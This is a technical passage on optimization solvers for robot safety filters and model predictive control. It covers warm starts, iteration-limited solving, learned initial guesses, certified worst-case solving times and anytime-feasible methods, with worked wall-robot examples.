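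Interior-point methods usually gain the least from warm-starting, because they finish with almost no slack at the binding constraints. Suppose the network now proposes 0.3 m/s, so the wall's slack should grow and its multiplier should fall to zero. With a slack of $10^{-8}$ and a multiplier of 1.5, the linearized equations allow almost no change in the slack. The computed step would make the multiplier negative, so the solver has to shorten the step. It may need several iterations to move away from the boundary.

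For a predictive filter, the natural initial guess is the previous plan shifted forward in time, which *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses as its warm start. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a controller can also shift the multipliers and the list of active constraints. It warns, however, that a warm start does not guarantee that the changed problem is feasible. A feasible guess does not guarantee a feasible result either, because a splitting solver can leave the feasible set in its first iteration.

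### When the old solution is a bad guess

Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall, where the limit is 0.5 m/s, and the network's proposed speed suddenly jumps from 0.3 m/s to 2 m/s. The old multiplier is zero because 0.3 m/s was within the limit. The warm-started splitting solver returns 1.15, 0.925 and 0.71 m/s in its first three iterations, while a cold start gives 1, 1 and 0.75 m/s. After three iterations, the robot is 0.21 m/s over the limit with the warm start and 0.25 m/s over without it, so the old solution has hardly helped.

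A warm start can be harmful when a new obstacle appears. If a robot is driving at 2 m/s across an open floor and a person steps out half a metre ahead, the previous solution is the unfiltered proposal of 2 m/s. One warm-started iteration returns 2 m/s again, whereas one iteration from a cold start would have returned 1 m/s. An active-set solver that changes one constraint per iteration needs at least ten iterations if its initial active set is wrong about ten constraints.

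A problem with nonlinear constraints may have several local solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A local solver tends to stay with the solution nearest its starting guess, even if another has become much better.

Safety filters are built for these situations. While the proposal is safe, the filter has nothing to correct, and its problem is easy to solve even without a warm start. The problem becomes hard when a constraint begins to bind. A missed deadline makes this worse, because the next solve starts from an older solution. If a failed solve leaves a NaN in the stored solution, every later solve will start from it until the program resets the guess.

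### One iteration per period

Some controllers deliberately leave the problem unsolved in each period and let the work carry over to the next. Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, call this time-distributed optimization. The controller stores an estimate $z$ of the solution, including multipliers if the solver uses them. In every period it measures the state $x_k$, improves the estimate with $\ell$ iterations on the new problem, and applies the first input:

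$$z_k = \mathcal T_\ell(z_{k-1}, x_k).$$

The best-known version is the real-time iteration scheme for nonlinear MPC. It uses sequential quadratic programming (SQP), which linearizes the constraints around the current guess, approximates the cost by a quadratic, solves the resulting QP and repeats. Solving one nonlinear problem accurately can take many QPs, but this scheme solves only one QP per control period. According to Liao-McPherson and colleagues, its applications include engines, cranes, race cars and wind turbines.

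The stored estimate makes the solver a dynamic system. Its error affects the machine's motion, which changes the problem and adds to the error. This feedback can make the wall robot unsafe. Suppose each iteration halves the difference between the stored speed and the current limit $\gamma d$, and the network's proposed speed is always above that limit. With γ = 5 per second and a period of 0.1 s, an exact solver keeps the robot off the wall. With one iteration per period, a robot that starts at rest half a metre away crosses the wall's position after 0.4 s and gets 5.6 cm beyond it.

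Robot and solver together form a linear system with two variables, the distance and the stored speed. The robot stays off the wall exactly when this system doesn't oscillate. Working out its eigenvalues gives the condition

$$\gamma T \ \le\ \frac{1-\sqrt c}{1+\sqrt c}, \qquad c = 2^{-\ell}.$$

| Iterations per period | Largest safe γT | Largest safe γT divided by the number of iterations |
|---|---|---|
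| 1 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 0.882 | 0.110 |
| exact solution | 1 | – |

Four iterations would have been enough for the robot above, which has γT = 0.5. The last column compares the schedules when the computing time per iteration is fixed. By this measure, one iteration in a short period is slightly better than several in a long one, because the solver always works on recent data. The comparison leaves out the delay while the solver runs and any computation done once per period, such as factorizing a matrix.

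### How far the solver lags behind

Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove a general bound on the solver's error. Let $e_k$ be the difference between the stored estimate and the exact solution in period $k$, and let $\Delta x_k$ be the change in the state until the next period. The exact solution moves by at most $b\|\Delta x_k\|$, where $b$ bounds how strongly it depends on the state. Before the new iterations begin, the error is therefore at most $\|e_k\| + b\|\Delta x_k\|$. If every iteration multiplies the error by at most $\eta < 1$, then

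$$\|e_{k+1}\| \ \le\ \eta^{\ell}\big(\|e_k\| + b\,\|\Delta x_k\|\big).$$

Applying this repeatedly shows that the initial error dies out and leaves at most

$$\frac{\eta^{\ell}}{1-\eta^{\ell}}\; b\,\max_k\|\Delta x_k\| .$$

If each iteration halves the error, one iteration per period leaves a lag as large as the solution's movement in one period, and three iterations leave a lag one-seventh as large. If each iteration removes only a tenth of the error, one iteration per period leaves a lag nine times as large as that movement.

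The bound holds only while $\|e_k\| + b\|\Delta x_k\|$ stays below the solver's convergence radius $R$, the distance from the solution within which the iterations are sure to converge. Liao-McPherson and colleagues ensure this by requiring an initial error of at most $R/2$ and state changes of at most

$$\frac{R\,(1-\eta^{\ell})}{2b} .$$

In a safety filter, the exact solution also depends on the network's proposal. The same argument applies if $\Delta x_k$ includes the change in the proposal, and it shows why a sudden jump in the proposal is so damaging. If the engineer limits how fast the proposal may change and can bound the other quantities, they can bound the solver's error and tighten the constraint to compensate.

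### Conditions for stability and constraint satisfaction

The coupled system is stable if a disturbance shrinks on its way around the loop from solver error to state change and back. More iterations reduce the solver's part of this loop. Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove that some finite number of iterations is enough under the following conditions:

- The exact controller drives the machine to its target and tolerates small errors in its actions.
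- The solver converges at least at a constant rate from a close enough start.
- The exact solution changes at a bounded rate with the state. For nonlinear inequalities, this requires the gradients of the binding constraints to be linearly independent and the cost to curve upward along the directions that remain free.

If the initial guess is also accurate enough and outside disturbances are small, the paper concludes that the machine satisfies its constraints too. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the permitted state change grows without limit as the number of iterations increases, but by the formula above it never exceeds $R/(2b)$. The conclusion therefore also requires the state to change slowly enough from one period to the next, however many iterations the solver runs. This problem does not arise for a solver that converges from any starting point, because $R$ can then be as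 large as necessary.

The theorems don't give a practical iteration count, and Liao-McPherson and colleagues expect the numbers from their proofs to be too conservative for certifying a controller. Their simulation of a car changing lanes at 30 m/s in gusty wind is more encouraging. With one iteration per control period, the car's path was nearly indistinguishable from that of exact MPC, and with two, the car satisfied the 7° limit on its yaw angle exactly. But the simulation ignored computing time. In MATLAB on a 2015 laptop, one iteration took 0.067 s on average and 0.75 s at worst, both longer than the 0.04 s control period.

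For linear systems whose only constraints are input limits, Karapetyan, Balta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Finite-Time Behavior of Suboptimal Linear Model Predictive Control*, give an explicit count. A sufficient condition is

$$\eta^{\ell} \ <\ \frac{1-\beta}{\sigma\kappa + \omega(1-\beta)} .$$

Here exact MPC multiplies a measure of the distance to the target by β in each period. σ measures how strongly solver errors disturb the state, κ measures how much the state adds to the next solver error, and ω measures how much an old error can grow before the new iterations reduce it. With β = 0.9, σκ = 1 and ω = 2, four iterations are enough if each halves the error. The controller needs 24 if each removes a tenth of the error, and 248 if each removes a hundredth.

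The solver in this result clips every iterate to the input limits, so its answer stays within them even if it stops early. But it doesn't constrain the state, so it can't keep a robot away from a wall. Both theorems also assume that the exact controller brings the machine to rest at a target. A safety filter may violate this assumption, because it follows whatever the network outputs and may leave the machine moving along a boundary indefinitely.

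### Sampling faster instead of iterating more

The state changes less in a shorter period, so faster sampling also reduces the solver's lag. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*. They treat the machine as slow and the solver as fast. The solver would converge to the exact solution if the state stood still, and the controller would bring the machine to its target if the solver were always exact. When the solver is fast enough relative to the machine, both happen in the combined system.

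Their controller may also use a simplified model that leaves out fast parts of the machine, such as the current in a motor. By the theorem, if the sampling period is short enough, the machine converges exponentially to its target and its state never leaves the region where the MPC problem is feasible. The controller applies the stored input first and updates the estimate during the period, so the analysis allows a full period for computing.

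The proof assumes that the solver converges exponentially from every starting guess for every feasible state, which is a demanding requirement for a nonlinear problem. It also assumes that the neglected dynamics become faster in proportion to the sampling rate, but a real motor's inductance is fixed. The proof shows that a short enough sampling period exists but doesn't compute it. Even when the problem is feasible, the truncated plan may still violate some constraints.

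Di Gregorio and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-link arm that has a motor only at its first joint and must swing up to balance. With one SQP iteration every 0.005 s, the method performed about as well as exact MPC, and the arm reached its balance point from all 30 random starting states. With a period of 0.07 s and a motor whose electrical response was ten times slower, the arm oscillated. Both settings changed at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the oscillation came from the longer period. In a separate test with the period held at 0.005 s, slowing the motor enough prevented the arm from balancing.

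### Learned warm starts

A neural network can supply the starting guess when the previous solution is poor or doesn't exist. *Faster Model Predictive Control via Self-Supervised Initialization Learning* (2024) notes that this is appealing for safety because the network affects only where the solver starts, and the solver still enforces the constraints. The solver does enforce them if it has time to converge.

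Sambharya, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Learning to Warm-Start for Real-Time Quadratic Optimization*, trained such a network for Douglas–Rachford splitting. The network receives the data of a QP and outputs a guess, and the solver runs a fixed number of iterations from it. Training minimizes how far one further iteration would move the result. The network thus learns guesses from which this particular solver makes good progress, which aren't always those nearest the solution, and training needs no solved examples. The learned guesses cut the number of iterations by 30 to 90% in the three applications tested. For the two control problems, training with 50 iterations gave these results:

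| Problem | Accuracy | Iterations without a learned start | Iterations with one | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected masses | 0.01 | 381 | 127 | 67% |
| Connected masses | 0.0001 | 1,019 | 663 | 35% |
| Vehicle | 0.01 | 639 | 48 | 92% |
| Vehicle | 0.0001 | 2,126 | 882 | 59% |

The relative gain shrinks at higher accuracy because the solver still has to do the slow final iterations. Sambharya and colleagues compared their network with a cold start and with starting from the solution of the most similar training problem. They drew the test problems independently, so there was no previous solution to reuse, as there usually would be in a running controller. *Warm-starting active-set solvers using graph neural networks* (2025) also compares against cold starts. Its network made the dual active-set solver DAQP about five times faster on the largest problems.

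Network guesses compare less favourably with warm starts from the previous solution. In *Accelerating nonlinear model predictive control through machine learning* (2020), solves that started from network guesses were about 45% slower on average than those that started from the shifted previous solution, but the longest solve was about 42% shorter. That could be a good trade for a controller with a hard deadline. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, contrast this result with earlier work on linear systems, where network guesses made active-set solvers about twice as fast.

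Which starting guess works best depends on the test and the success criterion. In *Model Predictive Control of a Multirotor UAV with a Cable-Suspended Payload* (Zeris, 2026), guesses from a Transformer network beat a start from zero on separate problems. In a continuous simulated flight, shifting the last solution was more efficient than using the network's guesses and tracked about equally well. Either way, solving took longer than the 0.2 s control period. In *Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets* (2019), starting from a network's guess produced a feasible and acceptably good solution sooner than starting from the solver's previous result, but took longer to reach a fixed duality gap.

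A controller with enough processors can solve each problem twice in parallel, once from the shifted solution and once from a learned guess, and use the better result, as in *AC4MPC* (Reiter, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2026).

### Guarantees over a distribution of problems

Sambharya and colleagues also bound the average residual on new problems by the average residual in training plus a term that shrinks as the solver runs more iterations. However, an average residual of 0.001 could mean 0.001 on every problem, or zero on 999 problems and 1 on the thousandth.

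Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, obtain more useful numbers with PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which bounds the expected performance of a network with randomly drawn weights on new problems. They train the network to minimize this bound. The method works for a fixed number of iterations and for any measure the engineer can evaluate, including the share of problems that miss a required accuracy. For solvers without a network, they run the solver on sample problems and derive a similar bound from the results.

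Even a very good bound of this kind permits failures. If 99.9% of solves reach the required accuracy, a controller that solves at 200 Hz can miss it 720 times an hour. The bound also holds only with high probability, because the training sample could have been unrepresentative.

The larger difficulty is that the theory assumes problems are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In a running controller, each action influences the next problem, so the problems aren't independent. The distribution also changes if there is a different network in front of the filter or a kind of obstacle absent from the training data, and the bound then no longer applies. Exact verification, by contrast, covers every problem in a specified set.

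### The average case and the worst case

Suppose the earlier solver, which halves its error in every iteration, stops at an error of 0.001 m/s. In a normal period the old speed is off by 0.05 m/s, so a warm start takes six iterations, compared with nine for a cold start from zero. When the person steps out in front of the robot, the warm start begins at 2 m/s with an error of 1.5 m/s and takes eleven iterations, while the cold start still takes nine.

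Warm-starting has therefore cut the usual computing time by a third but made the worst case slightly longer. The program can avoid the longer worst case by computing the residual at both starting points and using the point with the smaller residual, but it still has to allow time for nine iterations in every period.

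## Can the solving time be bounded in advance?

An execution-time certificate is a proof, made before deployment, that the solver will finish within a stated time or number of steps on every problem the controller can encounter. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) requires that, before the control period ends, the solver either returns a solution of a stated accuracy or reports that no feasible point exists. If the solver reports infeasibility in time, the controller can still switch to its fallback.

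### Whether an iteration cap counts as a certificate

Nearly every solver lets the user set a maximum number of iterations, which limits the solving time. Wu and colleagues call this a "cheating" approach because it doesn't guarantee the quality of the answer. The objection is fair for many solvers. In the corner example, stopping the dual active-set solver one iteration early left the robot driving at four times the permitted speed.

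They also argue that a certificate has to cover optimality, because the safety guarantees of barrier filters and MPC assume an exactly solved QP. But feasible actions are enough for safety, as long as a barrier filter's actions also change at a bounded rate with the state. If every intermediate result of a solver is feasible, an iteration cap is a sufficient safety certificate. Optimality matters more for performance. Wu and colleagues' example is a car or drone that may leave its path in a sharp turn if the solver stops too soon.

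### An interior-point method with a fixed iteration count

The interior-point methods in most software choose their step lengths by rules of thumb. They usually converge in fewer than 50 iterations, but nobody has proved a limit on that number, and on some problems they diverge. EIQP converges somewhat more slowly, but its iteration count is known in advance.

The solver first writes the QP with nonnegative variables $z$ and constraints $Az \ge b$. Let $n$ be the number of variables plus the number of rows of $A$. EIQP then adds two positive numbers, τ and κ, to the optimality conditions. The enlarged problem has a solution in the limit even if the QP has none. If τ stays positive there, dividing $z$ by τ gives the solution of the QP. If κ stays positive instead, the QP is infeasible. The algorithm has three steps:

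1. Divide the problem data by a scale factor σ and set all variables, slacks and multipliers to 1. The products of paired variables then add up to $n+1$, and the residual is at most $n+1$, whatever the data.
2. In each iteration, solve one linear system and take the full step. This multiplies both quantities by exactly $1 - 0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}$.
3. After $N$ iterations, report infeasibility if $\tau < \kappa$, and otherwise return $z/\tau$.

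The constant is just below $\sqrt2 - 1$, the limit up to which the proof can show that a full step keeps all variables positive. To bring both quantities below an accuracy ε, the solver needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log\frac{n+1}{\varepsilon}}{-\log\left(1-\frac{0.414213}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right)} \right\rceil$$

iterations. For $n = 100$ and an accuracy of one in a million, each iteration removes about 4.1% of the error, which gives 438 iterations. Two more digits of accuracy raise the count to 548. Four times as many variables and constraints raise it to 948, because the count grows roughly with the square root of the size.

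All problems of the same size take the same number of iterations, however easy they are. A filter with two bounded actions and two barrier constraints has $n = 6$ and takes 93 iterations, even when the network's proposal is already safe. The dual active-set solver needed two iterations for the corner.

The accuracy ε applies to the rescaled problem, and undoing the scaling multiplies the constraint residual by $\sigma/\tau$. The possible violation of the original constraints therefore depends on the data, even though the iteration count does not. With σ = 100 and τ = 0.1, for example, an accuracy of $10^{-6}$ allows a violation of 0.001.

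The infeasibility test is also exact only in the limit. In the example with 438 iterations, the product τκ ends near $10^{-8}$, so the solver reports infeasibility whenever τ is below about $10^{-4}$. It could therefore report a feasible problem as infeasible if the solution or multipliers are extremely large. But when Wu and colleagues generated 100 infeasible QPs at each of several levels of conditioning, EIQP recognized all of them. OSQP missed some even with a limit of 500,000 iterations, and MATLAB's solver missed more as the conditioning worsened.

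They also timed EIQP on a desktop computer with an Apple M4 chip, as part of an MPC for a simulated F-16 aircraft with a control period of 50 ms and ε = $10^{-8}$:

| Periods in the plan | Solving time (ms) | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 | 0.0103 |

With 15 or 20 periods, the solver completed all its certified iterations before the deadline, but the aircraft still violated its constraints slightly. Wu and colleagues attribute the violations to worsening conditioning. A smaller ε can remove them but takes longer, so they recommend ten periods for this computer. On a much smaller problem, a barrier filter for a car following another, EIQP took 0.065 ms on average, about a fifth of the time MATLAB's two solvers took.

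### Faster on average, slower in the certified worst case

*A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method for problems whose only constraints are a lower and an upper bound on each variable. Each iteration first steps toward the solution, as far as the proof permits. A second step then moves the point back toward the middle of the feasible region so that the next iteration can take another long step.

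On a control problem with 40 variables, the method needed 29 iterations on average, while an earlier certified method by the same group always needed 202. Each iteration of the new method solves two linear systems instead of one, but the average time still fell from 3.4 to 0.66 ms.

The certified worst case, however, increased. The paper's formula gives a limit of 343 iterations for this problem, although its results table lists 271. At the measured speed, 343 iterations would take 7.7 ms. An engineer planning for the worst case would therefore have to reserve more than twice as much time for the new method as for the old one. The lower average frees the processor for other work and saves energy, but it doesn't allow a shorter control period.

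Wu and Braatz (2025), in *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity*, reduce the certified work from order $n^{3.5}$, as in EIQP, to order $n^3$. Their solver updates an approximate matrix inverse in small steps instead of solving a new linear system in every iteration. To bound the total work, they prove an exact iteration count and a limit on the number of updates.

Replacing each general constraint with a penalty for violating it ensures that the solver always has an action to return, but the solver no longer reports when the problem is infeasible. If no feasible action exists, or if the penalty is too small, the returned action breaks a constraint, and the controller needs a separate check to detect this.

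### Certifying an active-set solver region by region

Active-set solvers have an exponential worst case on QPs in general, but the worst case for a particular controller may be far lower, and an engineer can compute it offline. In *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming*, Arnström and Axehill (2020) do this by simulating the solver on all of the controller's possible problems at once.

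The analysis requires the matrix in the cost and the coefficients of the constraints to be fixed. The parameters, such as the measured state and the reference signal, may change only the linear part of the cost and the limits of the constraints, and only linearly. As long as a dual solver's list of active constraints stays the same, the quantities it computes are linear functions of the parameters. A decision such as which constraint is violated most therefore divides the space of parameters along flat boundaries. The analysis follows each piece separately and divides it again at the next decision, until the solver has finished in every piece. The principle is the same for primal solvers, although some boundaries are curved.

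The corner robot is small enough to work out by hand. Let the network always propose (2, 2) m/s, let γ be 1 per second, and let the distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the two walls be the parameters. The dual solver adds the most violated limit first, so there are five regions:

- Both distances are at least 2 m, and the solver adds no limit.
- Only the first wall is closer than 2 m, and the solver adds its limit.
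- Only the second wall is closer than 2 m, and the solver adds its limit.
- Both are closer than 2 m and $d_1 < d_2$, so the solver adds the first limit and then the second.
- Both are closer than 2 m and $d_2 < d_1$, so it adds them in the opposite order.

These five cases cover infinitely many positions, and they prove that the solver never adds more than two limits.

Near a boundary between regions, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are almost equal, a rounding error in the last digit can change which limit the solver adds first. On a harder problem, such a change can cause extra iterations or make the solver add and remove the same constraints forever. *Lift, Partition, and Project* (Arnström and Axehill, 2022) extends the analysis by treating the rounding error as an additional parameter with a known bound. The regions then overlap, and the analysis follows every possible behaviour in the overlap.

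They tested the extended method on an MPC for an inverted pendulum, with five variables and ten constraints. In exact arithmetic, a dual solver with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ needs at most eight iterations, while EIQP's formula gives more than 100 for a problem of this size. With errors of up to $10^{-4}$, they could no longer prove that the solver would finish within the 15-iteration limit. When they also raised the tolerance to $10^{-4}$, the worst case was nine iterations. The tolerance should therefore be at least as large as the errors, and the method can check whether a particular choice is sufficient. It takes the error bound as given, so someone still has to derive that bound from the solver's code.

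The same analysis can bound the constraint violation that remains if the solver always stops after eight iterations. This answers the objection that an iteration cap doesn't guarantee solution quality. An engineer can tighten the constraints by the largest possible violation and then use the cap safely.

All of this depends on having the problem data offline. A flat wall always gives the barrier constraint the same coefficients, and only the limit changes with distance. For a round pillar, the direction toward the obstacle changes as the robot moves, so the coefficients change too, and the regions lose the simple form that the analysis needs. The same happens with a nonlinear MPC that computes a new linear model in every period. EIQP's count covers both cases because it depends only on the size of the problem. The active-set count is much smaller, but a new model, cost or planning horizon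 requires a new analysis.

### Verifying a first-order method

First-order methods such as operator splitting have no natural last iteration, so the useful certificate concerns the error after a fixed number $K$. Ranjan and Stellato (2024), in *Verification of First-Order Methods for Parametric Quadratic Optimization*, search for the worst case directly. Let θ be the parameters of the problem, $z^0$ the starting point, and $T_\theta$ one iteration of the solver. They solve

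$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\theta,\,z^0}\ \ & \|z^K - z^{K-1}\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\ \ & z^{k+1} = T_\theta(z^k), \quad k = 0,\dots,K-1,\\
& \theta \in \Theta, \quad z^0 \in Z .
\end{aligned}$$

If the maximum is below the required accuracy, the solver reaches that accuracy on every problem in Θ from every starting point in $Z$. $Z$ can be a single point, for a cold start, or a larger set containing all the warm starts that might occur. Using the larger set makes it possible to certify a warm-started solver, which tests on sampled problems cannot do.

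For the wall robot the search is easy, because a cold-started splitting solver has its largest excess when the network proposes the highest speed. The excess calculated earlier, 2 mm/s after ten iterations for a proposal of 2 m/s at half a metre, is therefore an upper bound for all slower proposals.

In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The difficulty comes from clipping, because each clipped number is either at its limit or not, and the later iterations differ in each case. With 20 one-sided limits and 50 iterations, there are up to $2^{1000}$ combinations. Without constraints there is no clipping, and the problem becomes convex.

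Ranjan and Stellato therefore solve a relaxation, a convex problem that allows every true sequence of iterates and some impossible ones. Its maximum is never lower than the true worst case, so the solver passes if that maximum is below the required accuracy. Otherwise, the solver may still be accurate enough, but the engineer has to tighten the relaxation or allow more iterations. In tests that included an optimal control problem, the resulting bounds were much less pessimistic than those from classical convergence theory, which have to hold for every problem with the same general smoothness. The computation grows with the number of variables and with $K$.

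As in active-set certification, the cost matrix and the constraint coefficients must stay fixed. The quantity in the formula is the change between successive iterates, which can be small even when the constraint violation is large. For a safety filter, it would make more sense to maximize the violation itself.

### Filters that need no iterations

A closed-form filter avoids the question of convergence altogether. Besides the finite-step method of Autenrieb and colleagues for a single barrier constraint, there are formulas for several constraints at once. Write the constraints as $Au \le b$, and suppose that someone reveals the set $I$ of constraints that hold with equality at the solution. The multipliers and the action then follow from

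$$\lambda_I = (A_IA_I^\top)^{-1}(A_Iu_{\text{net}}-b_I), \qquad u_I = u_{\text{net}} - A_I^\top\lambda_I ,$$

where $A_I$ and $b_I$ contain only the rows in $I$. A guess for $I$ is correct if no multiplier is negative and $u_I$ satisfies all the other constraints.

*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) proves that such formulas cover every state of interest if a feasible action always exists and the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent. If the problem's functions are also smooth, the filter is Lipschitz continuous, as the barrier theorem requires.

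Finding $I$ is the remaining difficulty. Mestres and colleagues first try the set from the previous period and search for a new one only if it fails the test. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the filter had to search at only 8 of 3,000 sampling instants, but whether it can always meet a deadline depends on those eight. To ensure that a solution always existed, they also allowed the filter to violate the limits with a penalty, so the hard guarantee doesn't apply to this example.

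A search through all candidate sets always ends, because the number of linearly independent constraints can't exceed the number of inputs. A problem with two inputs and two constraints has four candidates. The quadrotor filter of Yun and colleagues has four variables and 110 inequalities, which give about six million candidates. On random problems, Mestres and colleagues found that the full search was faster than OSQP when there were many inputs and few constraints.

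*Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) starts from a simpler guess, the constraints that the network's proposal violates, and proves that the resulting action is the exact solution if and only if it passes the test above. The guess is always right if all the constraints are perpendicular, as they are for the corner robot. The robot's proposal of (2, 2) m/s violates both limits, and treating both as equations gives (0.5, 0.3) m/s at once. If the proposal violates only one constraint, the guess is right whenever correcting that violation moves the action no closer to any other limit.

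The guess can fail when constraints are oblique. Suppose a robot has one wall 0.5 m ahead, which limits $u_1$ to 0.5, and another at 45 degrees, which limits $u_1 + u_2$ to 1. The network proposes (2, 0), which violates both limits. Treating both as equations gives (0.5, 0.5), with multipliers of 2 and −0.5. The negative multiplier shows that the second limit should not be in the set. The nearest feasible action is (0.5, 0), so the guess would have pushed the robot sideways needlessly.

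The action (0.5, 0.5) is still safe at that instant, but a rule that accepts any action satisfying the constraints can make the output jump. A proposal of (2, −1) just satisfies the second limit, so the rule corrects only the first and returns (0.5, −1). A proposal of (2, −0.99) violates both limits, so the rule returns (0.5, 0.5). The output changes by 1.5 m/s although the proposal has barely changed, and the barrier theorem no longer applies. Goel's filter avoids this by searching for the exact solution whenever the guess fails the test.

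### From iterations to time on a processor

A limit on iterations bounds the total arithmetic only if the number of operations in each iteration is also bounded. EIQP ensures this by factorizing its matrix directly, whereas an iterative method for the linear system would take longer on some matrices than on others. In an active-set solver, the number of operations in an iteration depends on how many constraints are in the current set. The region analysis identifies that set at every step, so it also gives the number of operations.

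The same amount of arithmetic can take different amounts of time, because the processor may have to wait for data from memory or the operating system may interrupt the program. EIQP performs the same iterations on every car-following problem, yet its solving time had a mean of 0.065 ms and a standard deviation of 0.008 ms. For this filter, Wu and colleagues certify a time below 0.075 ms, which is only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. The iteration count is proved, but they obtain such times by measuring the solver on the processor, and they expect the time to be "almost surely" the same for all problems of equal size.

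The gap is wider in Goel's simulation of a vehicle that avoids two obstacles. The filter took 0.017 ms per step on average and 3.8 ms at most, which is 224 times the average. With only four candidate sets, extra arithmetic can't explain most of that difference, which probably came from the computer or the programming environment. The simulation's time step was 5 ms, so the slowest call took about three quarters of it.

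Engineers have two standard ways to bound a program's execution time. Static analysis derives an upper limit from the code and a model of the processor, but this limit is often far too high. Measurement gives exact times for the inputs tested, but no guarantee for the rest. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) combines measurement with the region analysis. If all problems in a region make the processor execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses, they all take the same time, so one measurement per region is enough.

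They tested this on DAQP, running on a small microcontroller to control an inverted pendulum. Each problem had ten variables and 20 constraints. The analysis found 89,149 regions in 14 seconds, and solving one problem from each on the microcontroller took about ten minutes. The slowest needed 136,809 processor cycles. A million further random problems each took exactly the predicted number of cycles. A commercial static analyser gave a limit of 5.7 million cycles, about 40 times the true worst case.

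The number of regions grows quickly with the planning horizon, from 2,003 for 6 periods to more than 1.5 million for 14. Arnström and colleagues skip any region whose sequence of steps is only the beginning of another region's sequence, but the measurements for 14 periods still took two and a half hours.

The result also depends on three conditions. The processor must start every solve in a known state, so the program empties the instruction cache first. Nothing may interrupt the solver. Within an iteration, the instructions it runs must depend only on the current set of constraints, not on the numerical values. A routine search for the smallest entry in a list can break this last condition because it stores a new minimum more often for some lists than for others, so Arnström and colleagues had to rewrite parts of DAQP.

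A microcontroller that runs only the controller can meet these conditions, but a robot's main computer generally can't, because the solver shares memory and processor time with vision and mapping programs. Even a solver with a proven iteration count can miss its deadline on such a computer.

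## Can a solver be safe to interrupt at any moment?

Missing a deadline does little harm if the controller can safely apply whatever the solver has computed so far. An anytime-feasible solver allows this because every intermediate result satisfies the constraints. The primal active-set method in the corner example had this property once it had found a feasible start. Similar methods exist for nonlinear constraints and for whole plans, but the plan they return when interrupted may be far from optimal.

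### Why a feasible plan is enough

Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999) proved in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control (Feasibility Implies Stability)* that MPC doesn't need optimal plans. If every plan is feasible and has a sufficiently lower objective value than the one before, the machine satisfies its constraints and settles at its target.

Let a plan $\mathbf u = (u_0,\dots,u_{N-1})$ from state $x$ cost

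$$V(x,\mathbf u) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N).$$

The stage cost $\ell$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. In the terminal set, every step of the terminal controller must lower the terminal cost $V_f$ by at least the stage cost of that step.

The proof uses the shifted plan $\tilde{\mathbf u}$. Dropping the first input removes $\ell(x,u_0)$ from the cost. The appended input adds a stage cost, but $V_f$ falls by at least as much. If $x^+$ is the next state, then

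$$V(x^+,\tilde{\mathbf u}) \le V(x,\mathbf u) - \ell(x,u_0).$$

With an exact model, the shifted plan is also feasible, so the controller can start the solver there and accept any feasible plan whose cost is no higher. If the solver finds no such plan in time, the controller keeps the shifted plan. Summed over all periods, the inequality limits the total of the stage costs along the machine's path to at most the cost of the first plan. The stage costs must therefore shrink to zero, which brings the machine to its target.

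Suppose the wall robot should stop 0.2 m from the wall, and the stage cost is its distance from that point. At 0.5 m from the wall, the plan of 2, 1 and 0 m/s has stage costs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, or 0.4 in total. One period later, the shifted plan has a total cost of 0.1. The total has fallen by 0.3, which is the stage cost of the first period.

The theorem also requires the planned inputs to be small when the machine is near its target. Otherwise, a plan could take the machine far from the target before bringing it back.

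The argument for stability fails for a safety filter, because the filter's objective, $\|u_0-u_{\text{net}}\|^2$, can jump whenever the network's proposal changes. The constraints still hold, so a predictive filter can apply the first input of any feasible plan.

### Gradient descent with a safety filter

One way to obtain feasible intermediate results is to treat the solver itself as a system that needs a safety filter. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, let the solver's guess $z$ move continuously down the gradient of the objective $f$. A barrier filter keeps it within the constraints $g_i(z)\le 0$:

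$$\dot z = \arg\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v+\nabla f(z)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla g_i(z)^\top v \le -\alpha\, g_i(z).$$

This is the barrier condition from the first section with $h=-g_i$. A guess that starts feasible stays feasible, and its objective value never rises. If the initial guess is infeasible, its constraint violation decays at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$, where $t$ is time inside the solver.

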